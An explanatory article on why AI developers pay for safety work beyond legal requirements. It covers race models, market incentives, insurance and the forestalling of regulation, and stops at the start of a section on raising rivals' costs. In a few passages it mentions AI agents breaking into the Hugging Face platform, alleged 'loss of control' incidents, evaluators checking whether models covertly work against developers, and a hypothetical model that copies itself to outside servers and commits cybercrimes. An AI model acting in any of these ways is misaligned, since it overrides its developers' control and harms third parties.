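# Self-funded safety work by AI developers: incentives, competitive effects and relation to public regulation

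## What self-funded safety work is and who benefits from it

In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The company acted voluntarily; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

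Self-funded safety work is safety research, safeguards, testing, grants or standards work that an AI developer pays for beyond what the law requires. Most discussion of it concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Some of the money goes into safety infrastructure, which consists of shared resources for making AI safer, such as common tests, incident-reporting channels, secure computing and outside evaluators.

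Because the definition refers to the law, what counts as self-funded safety work changes when the law changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, documents that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Most such practices were still voluntary when the review appeared, but a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal duties. Once the law requires a test that a company had been running by choice, running it counts as compliance.

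Self-funded safety work benefits quite different groups. Who benefits affects why developers pay for work that no law requires, whether paying helps or hurts them against their rivals, and whether the spending replaces government regulation or shapes the regulation that follows.

### Four kinds of work

Some safety work makes a product easier to sell. Anthropic's prospectus for its share listing says it has strict guardrails and "trusted access" programmes to block misuse of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These measures help Anthropic win sales because they make its product less likely to cause customers trouble. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates the general point with cars, noting that people would not pay much for one without working brakes. Much security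 work belongs in the same category, although customers seldom see it. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and it reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The public also benefits, since a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, but Anthropic would want to protect its trade secrets anyway.

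Open research is different because anyone can use the results. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a scientific network that will develop tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children (OpenAI, *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). If the network publishes its tools, OpenAI's competitors can use them as freely as OpenAI can. Several developers and philanthropies also jointly pay for independent research through a fund of more than $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*).

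A narrower group benefits from services that developers share among themselves. Threat reports are the usual example. A developer describes how people tried to misuse its models, and other developers can then look for the same pattern. Anthropic published one in September 2026, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Journalists and governments also read such reports, but they are most directly useful to companies that face the same attackers.

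Finally, developers pay for standards and evaluators that outsiders rely on. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Governments, customers and the public cannot look inside OpenAI, so they stand to gain most from honest findings. OpenAI confirmed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google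 are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the three companies are planning a standards authority, which would have the same audience.

These kinds of work overlap, and a contract can include more than one. Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help debug them, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for that work. Goodfire will publish what it finds, but OpenAI is largely buying an engineering service.

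### Why a company would underfund some kinds

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The developer gains a customer and the user gets the images, but the victim suffers psychological and social harm, which the product's price does not reflect. Because the victim is not a customer, she also cannot respond by taking her business elsewhere.

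Suppose a safety measure costs a company *c*, brings the company a benefit *b*, and brings everyone else a benefit *e*. A company that cares only about profit will fund the measure only when *b* is greater than *c*, but society gains whenever *b* + *e* is greater than *c*. Such a company will therefore not fund a measure whose cost lies between *b* and *b* + *e*, even though society would gain from it.

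Bengio and colleagues call the result a market failure. They say it is worse when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, because companies then have less reason to invest in safety. Lawsuits could in principle make developers pay for the harm, but it is uncertain how well existing liability law can do this for AI, since responsibility is spread among model developers, the companies that build applications on the models, and users. Bengio and colleagues predict a shortfall in safety investment from companies' incentives but do not measure it, and they suitably state the prediction in conditional terms.

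Published research has a further problem because it is a public good, which others can use without paying for it or using it up. In a hypothetical case, a test for a dangerous capability costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Its total value to them is $20 million, twice the cost. But a developer that built the test alone would lose $6 million, while each of its four rivals would gain $4 million without paying. Each developer therefore prefers to wait for another to build it. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving the cost to others.

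Competition adds a pressure separate from free-riding. OpenAI's 2019 publication describes a collective action problem in which every company would prefer to release safe systems, but many believe they can't take the time to do so because a rival might reach the market first. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American developers. A rival can profit from a published method by copying it, but it profits from a delay by not delaying its own release. Economists would count the lost weeks as a safety cost, which is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a model safer.

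Applied to the four kinds of work, these ideas imply that product safeguards should attract the most money, at least against failures that customers notice and suffer themselves. Commercial demand funds the safety that customers can perceive, which only roughly matches the safety they need. Developers know what safety problems arose in training and how models performed on internal tests, but much of that information never becomes public. An OpenAI paper gives the hypothetical example of a company selling drone software with a popular feature that explains the software's decisions. The explanations reassure customers more than they clarify, so the feature helps sell the software without making anyone safer.

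Open research should suffer most from free-riding, except where the developer needs the answer for its own models and loses little by publishing it. Services shared among developers are more promising because the group is small enough for members to see who contributes and hold back from those who do not. Researchers at OpenAI argue that cooperation is also easier when companies trust one another, when a company loses little if others defect, and when a failure anywhere would damage the whole industry. As an example of the last condition, they cite American nuclear power, where operators responded to the Three Mile Island accident by setting up and paying for a private body to evaluate plants.

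A developer that pays outside evaluators also risks an embarrassing finding, while most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing. One would therefore expect developers to fund too little of this work, or to fund it on terms that suit them. Philanthropy has filled part of the gap. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Stan reports that the next wave of philanthropic money depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies, so this funding is still partly tied to the industry.

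### The motives that people propose

Developers nonetheless pay for work of all four kinds. Possible explanations include ordinary commercial interest, moral conviction and political calculation, and several may hold at once.

Customer trust is the simplest incentive. If buyers prefer a developer they consider careful, safety spending is a form of quality control. But some of this trust is in the industry as a whole. An OpenAI paper notes that the airline industry benefits commercially because governments are vigilant about safety and investigate every incident in detail. A passenger who trusts flying in general does not reward any one airline for it, so companies can free-ride here as well.

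Developers also want to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. Anthropic told investors that safety incidents might force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also acknowledged that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This motive is strongest for failures that a court can trace to one company and weak for the diffuse harms that concern Bengio and colleagues.

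Recruitment matters in a field where a few skilled researchers are worth a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this process a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own recollection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer on AI, likes the mechanism but warns that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its value to recruits. The practice can still spread if rivals believe the candidates, and Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good all the same.

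Developers themselves put conviction first among their motives. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. The company's ownership at least makes it possible for conviction to drive spending. Public shareholders will have no voice in how Anthropic is run, as a columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so its founders can spend on safety against investors' wishes, or stop spending on it.

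The remaining two motives concern government. A developer may pay for safety work to influence the rules. Amodei's November essay proposes federal legislation based on five principles, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access much like an employee's), and presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following that framework. If Congress passed such a law, a company already following it would have less to change than its competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The facts are consistent with both the accusation and his own account, because a company that sincerely thinks its practices are right would also want them in the law.

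A developer may instead hope to delay the rules, expecting legislators to feel less urgency when companies appear to be dealing with the problem. Critics point to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House on the company's behalf in September 2026. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules which "unduly constrain or delay AI development". According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the group is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. An opponent of the group told Reuters that some industry leaders pay "lip service" to regulation. OpenAI replied that the donation was personal, and Reuters also relayed a report that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. A company's president can fund political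 aims that differ from the company's public position, but the case does not show that OpenAI spends on safety to delay legislation.

### What evidence can show about motives

Companies' own statements are the most direct evidence and the least reliable, partly because they change with the audience. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry slowed down too. A month later, when its shares were already trading, the company announced a delay that it had imposed only on itself. The prospectus's long list of dangers is also weak evidence of conviction, because companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to an expert on share listings who spoke to CBS News.

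A company's conduct is better evidence, especially when it requires a large sacrifice and few people notice it, because customer trust and recruitment are then hard to invoke as explanations. However, most of the measures outsiders know about are ones a company chose to announce. Anthropic lost time through its delay, but the delay also gave Amodei an example to cite alongside his proposals for legislation.

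Economic models show what a company would do if it cared only about profit. This helps establish whether conviction is needed to explain a given kind of spending, though it cannot establish that conviction is absent. Controlled experiments can isolate a single cause, for instance by varying only who pays an auditor, but a result from one setting may not apply to the board of an AI company. Older industries have longer records, so researchers can follow voluntary programmes for years and see whether regulation came anyway, but how closely chemicals or nuclear power resemble AI is a matter of judgement. Share prices reveal how investors expect safety measures to affect profits, which may have little to do with why managers adopted them.

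The history of laws and industry bodies shows who asked for what and in which order, but the order alone doesn't show what caused a company to act. OpenAI announced its four evaluators a few days after California sued. Arrangements with four organisations, each with its own terms of access, probably took longer than that to negotiate. The White House agreement is a likelier influence, though OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators before signing it. ITPro wrote that OpenAI itself admitted political pressure had forced its hand, but in the sentence ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House agreement.

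## Economic models of why a developer pays for safety

Most economic models of AI development assume that a company cares only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call this a kind of worst case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, because they think companies' other motives mostly favour caution. A model that leaves out those motives should, if anything, understate what a real company spends on safety.

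A purely commercial company has some reason to pay for safety, because a catastrophe would destroy its profits. Most race models include only that reason. Other models add customers who pay more for a safer product, or courts that make a company compensate the people it harms.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling μ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

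A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 after any disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case no team knows any capability, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × enmity. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that event it now faces an extra risk ε of losing everything, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

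*s* = μ / (*n* × enmity)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose total safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to 0% and 60%, respectively. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because teams then differ more in skill and skimping on safety helps them less.

Information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. When two teams have full enmity and μ is 2, they choose total safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33% chance of disaster, and if both capabilities are known to everyone, the chance is 42%. A team that knows it is weak can't expect to win safely, so it cuts its precautions. A leader that sees a rival just behind does the same to stay ahead.

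Adding teams usually increases the danger too. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, so total speed and the risk of catastrophe both rise.

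The number of firms also affects whether they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Below a critical number they do, and above it they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so firms "may as well participate" and hope to win.

The effect of extra resources depends on the same threshold. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. This can still reduce the risk in a market with few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it increases the risk in a crowded market. On this account, growing wealth does not by itself make developers more careful.

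Bueno de Mesquita also suggests that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety. This could explain Amodei's support for legislation without assuming that he is public-spirited or wants to burden competitors.

### A worked example

A simpler race model shows why more competitors mean more risk. Its payoffs are invented for illustration, and it does not estimate any real danger. Each of *n* developers has a budget of 1 and spends *x* on speed and 1 − *x* on safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total speed. The winner causes a disaster with probability *x*. It earns a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. Losers earn nothing.

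If its rivals' speeds add up to *Y*, a developer that chooses *x* expects to earn

*x*/(*x* + *Y*) × (1 − *x*)

The first factor is its chance of winning and the second is its chance of keeping the prize. A little more speed raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/*x* − 1/(*x* + *Y*), and lowers the second at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − *x*). The developer stops adding speed when the two rates are equal. In equilibrium all developers choose the same speed, so *x* + *Y* = *nx*, and the condition becomes

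(*n* − 1)/(*nx*) = 1/(1 − *x*)

Multiplying out gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *x*) = *nx*, and therefore

*x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1)

This is also the chance of disaster, which is 33% with two developers and 44% with five, and approaches 50% as the number grows. The developers would all earn more if they agreed to go slower, because each wins with probability 1/*n* at any common speed, and a lower speed reduces the chance of disaster. The example exaggerates the benefit of such an agreement because it gives no value to having AI sooner.

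Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a single firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to slower development, because its competitors slow down in response. The same happens in the example with two developers. If one commits to a speed of 0.28 instead of 0.33, the other's best reply is 0.32. The chance of disaster falls from 33% to 30%, and both developers expect to earn slightly more.

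A larger commitment reduces the developer's own earnings. If the first developer commits to a speed of 0.10, its rival slows to 0.23 and the chance of disaster falls to 19%, but the first developer's expected earnings drop from 0.33 to 0.27 while its rival's rise to 0.54. A company that cared only about profit would make the small commitment and refuse the large one, so restraint is evidence that a developer cares about more than profit only beyond a certain size. Nobody knows whether a real delay, such as Anthropic's six weeks, is that large.

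When one laboratory slows down for safety, its rivals may not follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which every laboratory keeps a business of some value if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner also receives a prize. When one of three laboratories slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times that basic business. If it is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals do not respond to a small slowdown. If one laboratory slows by more, its rivals also slow, but by less, and the reduction in risk is still much smaller than under a rule that binds all of them.

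### When rivals would cooperate

A developer's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects from the others and on what it loses if they disappoint it. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help developers cooperate, by which they mean developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will do likewise:

- **High trust:** each developer thinks the others will probably be careful.
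- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if all are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a developer loses little if it is careful and the others aren't.
- **Low advantage:** a developer gains little by rushing while the others are careful.
- **Shared downside:** all of them suffer if all rush.

Suppose two developers earn 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 0. Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Trust doesn't change this, because a developer certain that its rival will be careful still earns 4 by rushing and only 3 by being careful.

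Now suppose that rushing past a careful rival earns only 2. A developer then does best to be careful if the other is, and it will choose caution if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful. If being careful alone also earns 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold falls to one-third. Trust therefore starts to matter once the reward for rushing has fallen, and developers need less of it when being careful alone leaves them less badly off.

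The strategies Askell and colleagues recommend include joint work on shared research and engineering problems and more outside oversight of AI development. Self-funded safety work could support both. A developer that admits independent evaluators gives its rivals some reason to believe its promises, provided they can learn what the evaluators found. A shared safety test reduces what each developer spends on being careful, so a careful developer loses less if others are careless. Neither outside evaluation nor shared testing does much to reduce the reward for being first, which is the obstacle in the version of the game where trust does not help.

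### What a safer model can earn

The race models above do not include customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a supply chain in which one AI provider sells access to several competing companies. In the paper's example, these companies are travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that has such an accident loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider bears neither loss directly.

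In the game, the provider first decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency then decides how much training to add with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

The provider pays for safety because a safer model saves the agencies money, and the provider can charge them for part of the saving. But it bears the whole cost of its own training, while bargaining leaves some of the gain with the agencies, so it may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates its fee separately. A similar problem discourages any single developer from building a test that all developers could use.

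Competition, by contrast, pushes the agencies to invest more in safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its competitors. This shift in business adds little to the industry's total profit, so each agency generally invests more in safety than the agencies would if they decided together.

Tsoy's formulas allow a rough calculation for agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes, at the middle of Tsoy's scale. With two agencies, a given cost saving is worth a third more to the agency that makes it than to the industry as a whole. With five, it is worth 2.3 times as much.

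But adding competitors doesn't always make the model safer. Going from two agencies to five also shrinks each one's sales, and in the same calculation the value of a cost saving to a single agency falls by about a third. Each agency then has less reason to invest, though still more than is best for the industry as a whole. With enough agencies, total investment rises again because the provider can collect fees from all of them for the same safety training.

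These results are compatible with the race models because the two concern competition at different levels. Travel agencies competing for customers want a safer chatbot, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, while competition among developers to be first gives them a reason to hurry. A company like OpenAI could face both pressures at once.

The two kinds of model also concern different harms. Tsoy deals with errors such as toxic replies and bad advice and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk.

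Adding a safety premium to the worked example brings the two pressures together. Suppose customers pay more for safer models, so that the prize is multiplied by 1 + (1 − *x*). A completely safe winner would earn twice the original prize, and a completely reckless one would earn no premium. A developer now expects *x*/(*x* + *Y*) × (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*), and the equilibrium condition becomes

(*n* − 1)/(*nx*) = 1/(1 − *x*) + 1/(2 − *x*)

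The extra term on the right is the premium that a developer loses by going faster. The premium lowers the chance of disaster from 33% to about 26% with two developers, and from 44% to about 37% with five. Five developers with a premium are therefore still more dangerous than two without one.

Raising the premium has limited further effect. If it grows without limit in the same form, the risk approaches 20% for two developers and 29% for five. A premium reduces the effect of competition but doesn't remove it, because a developer has to win the race to collect the premium and so always has some incentive to hurry. Market evidence is needed to determine how large a premium developers actually earn.

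### Damage larger than a company's assets

Liability could give developers a reason to protect people who are not their customers, but this incentive is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and even a large company can be judgment-proof if the catastrophe is big enough.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $0.5 billion, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $50 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of damage would save the public $2.5 billion in expected damage but save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

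*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that compulsory insurance can correct much of this distortion. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion a year. If the insurer could verify the safeguard and cut the premium by $2.5 billion, the developer would gain by spending the $1 billion. The developer would not buy the policy voluntarily, because it would pay $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.5 billion. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents that found that companies with limited assets took less care, and one study of drilling that found that an insurance requirement improved outcomes. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

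Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care once someone else will pay for its accidents. Whether insurance makes AI safer on balance depends on how well insurers counter this, for instance by inspecting developers, adjusting premiums to what they find and leaving part of each loss with the policyholder. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes failed to do so, and have sometimes underpriced policies to gain market share. Pricing is especially hard for a new technology whose worst accidents have not happened.

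Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, through either a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders. The rules would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the risk would stay with that company. A specialised insurer might also pay for research that no single developer would fund, much as car insurers in the United States jointly support an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings.

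Insurance is most useful where customers put little pressure on developers. Buyers can respond to a faulty product by paying less for it or going elsewhere, which leaves less for liability and insurance to correct. Trout contrasts this with a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes against people who never bought anything from the developer. But insurers can also go bankrupt, and a policy would be worth little in a disaster on the scale that race models assume, because the insurer and the policyholders might not survive.

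Making developers pay for all the harm their AI causes would not necessarily lead to the right amount of caution, because they do not capture all of its benefits, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition*. They find that a monopolist releases AI at the right time when the ratio of uncompensated harm to its own liability equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If consumers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, a monopolist should bear a third of the harm, and one that bore all of it would wait too long. This result applies only to the timing of release, not to how courts should compensate victims.

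### How much depends on the assumptions

Economists disagree about whether developers should be able to see one another's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information increases the danger. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that adjust their speed over time and find that both can choose to pace themselves, but that hiding capabilities until release makes this restraint harder to sustain.

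*Racing to Ruin* (2026) helps explain the difference. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety once, so they cannot respond to what their rivals do. When firms can respond, and disaster risk is high relative to profits, each prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. Visibility is therefore useful when it lets developers verify restraint, but it may encourage them to hurry when it shows only how close a competitor has come.

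The premium in the worked example encourages safety only if customers can tell safe models from dangerous ones. If they could not, and paid every winner double, the developers would choose the same speeds as before, and the risk would stay at 33% and 44%. A trusted outside evaluator could restore the incentive by letting buyers base the premium on what a developer actually did.

The assumption of a single winner is also questionable. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers often learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes, and that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can sell AI at once, and whichever releases first gets a larger market share. Competition can still make both release too early. But when internal tests reveal little and the firms' technologies are similar, they may release too late, because each waits to learn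 from the other's release whether the product is safe.

Gan's model also lacks a winner-takes-all prize, and a year's head start only multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The chance of catastrophe is still 53% with two laboratories and 75% with three. The three-laboratory figure falls to 49% if the prize is half as sensitive to speed. The direction of these results is more informative than their size. The percentages are illustrative because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would race at an assumed pace.

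Economic models also differ on whether a worse catastrophe would deter developers from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it would not, because the catastrophe hurts every player equally and so drops out of the comparison that determines when each player deploys. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that low risk leads to perpetual racing while high risk rules it out. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has moved beyond what is currently safe, so a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. Fear of catastrophe probably restrains a developer only to the extent that it believes its own restraint would reduce the danger.

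Race models generally assume that safety work slows development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, explicitly treats safety standards as costly measures that slow development. Tsoy, by contrast, assumes that additional safety training never makes a model less useful. That may be reasonable for training a model to avoid bad advice, but it is less so for delaying a release until outsiders have tested it. Safety research can also change the trade-off by making a given speed of development less dangerous.

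When safety research becomes more productive, developers can respond by going faster, which offsets part of the reduction in risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept their original pace. But they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

In the worked example, competition leads developers to offset the whole safety improvement by moving faster. Suppose a published discovery halves the chance of disaster at every speed, so that the winner causes one with probability *x*/2. Two developers then double their speed from 0.33 to 0.67, and the chance of disaster remains 33%.

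## Economic models of voluntary safety and regulation

The race and market models leave out the possibility that a developer pays for safety work to delay or shape a law. Economists developed theories of both motives in studies of competition and pollution long before anyone applied them to AI.

### Volunteering just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that pollutes and a public that wants less pollution. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the balance of pressure determines how much more cleanup the law requires. Companies then produce and sell their goods.

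Campaigning for a pollution law is costly because citizens have to learn how pollution affects them, agree on what to ask for and lobby for it. They will campaign only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. An industry can therefore prevent the law by voluntarily cutting pollution just enough that a campaign would cost citizens more than they would gain from the law.

This example applies the idea to AI with invented numbers. A safety level *s* is worth 100*s* to the public and costs the industry 100*s*². A law would set *s* = 0.5, which maximises the public's benefit minus the industry's cost. The public would gain 50 and the industry would pay 25.

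If a campaign costs the public 20 and always succeeds, the public ends up with 50 − 20 = 30. But if the industry volunteers *s* = 0.3, the public already has 30 and gains nothing by campaigning. The industry pays 9 instead of 25. If the campaign costs 40, the public could expect only 10 from it, so *s* = 0.1 is enough. For any campaign cost *k* below 50, the industry volunteers

*s* = (50 − *k*)/100

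Above 50, citizens would not campaign even if the industry did nothing, so it does nothing.

| Case | Safety level | Public's net gain | Industry's cost | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign costs 20, law passes | 0.5 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Campaign costs 20, industry volunteers | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Campaign costs 40, law passes | 0.5 | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Campaign costs 40, industry volunteers | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
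| Campaign costs 20, public mistakes 0.1 for 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Forestalling is efficient in the second and fourth rows, even though it produces less safety than the law, because nobody spends money on a campaign. The industry keeps the whole saving. A law that citizens could get without a campaign would be better still, with a total gain of 25. The public does badly in the fourth row because campaigning is expensive, and it would have done no better by campaigning for the law.

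Maxwell and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that forestalling regulation can benefit the public as well as the industry. In the case they focus on, each unit of voluntary clean-up reduces the clean-up that the law would add by less than one unit. Voluntary action therefore raises the total clean-up that a campaign for regulation would eventually achieve, and the industry has to offer more to prevent a campaign.

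The illustration can include this effect if the law sets a safety level of 0.5 plus half of whatever the industry has volunteered. To prevent a campaign that costs 40, the industry must now volunteer 0.2. The public gets 20, twice what it would have had from campaigning against an industry that did nothing. But to prevent a campaign that costs 20, the industry would have to volunteer 0.6, at a cost of 36. It accepts the law instead, which costs it only 25.

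Forestalling therefore happens only when campaigning is neither too cheap nor too expensive. In the modified illustration, if a campaign costs 26, the industry volunteers 0.48 and the public gets 48. If it costs 24, the industry no longer finds volunteering worthwhile, so the public has to campaign and ends up with 26. The industry is slightly worse off too. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues warn that governments could harm both sides by subsidising citizens' campaigns.

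Free-riding also limits forestalling, since a company benefits from the absence of a law whether or not it helped to prevent it. Companies that coordinate can forestall laws over a wider range of campaign costs, so the economists favour antitrust rules that allow coordination.

They also looked for evidence in American emissions of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation restricted them. Releases were lower in states where more residents belonged to conservation groups, which the economists use as a measure of the threat of regulation. This fits the model, but it doesn't establish that companies were responding to that threat. The federal government had required companies to disclose their releases since 1987, and companies in environmentally minded states may also have worried about customers and neighbours.

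### When forestalling harms the public

The favourable results depend on people judging voluntary measures correctly. In the last row of the table, a campaign would cost 20, but people mistake a safety level of 0.1 for 0.3. They do not campaign and get 10 instead of 30, while the industry pays 1 instead of 9. The total gain is still higher than if they had campaigned, so comparing totals would make the mistake look like an improvement on the law, even though the public loses 20 and the industry saves 24. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides experimental evidence on how likely such mistakes are. It finds that fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules.

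Voluntary measures must also last. Maxwell and colleagues assume that they are binding, as when a company builds cleaner equipment into its factories. An AI developer can more easily cancel a testing programme or rewrite its safety framework. Lyon, one of the three economists, argues in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that the public is unlikely to lose from forestalling, because citizens keep the resources they saved by not campaigning and can campaign later if industry does too little. In the illustration, this argument holds if a later campaign also costs 20. If the original campaign would have cost 20 only because of a recent scandal, a later one might cost 60, and the industry could then abandon its safety measures without provoking a law.

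The model also assumes that the people who benefit from safety are the ones who campaign for regulation. But an AI accident could hurt people in other countries, who have little influence over the legislature in the developer's country. An industry that wants to prevent a law needs to satisfy only the people who could get one passed.

### Raising rivals' costs

The forestalling model assumes that all companies in an industry are alike. But companies that can comply with a law more cheaply than their rivals may want it to pass.

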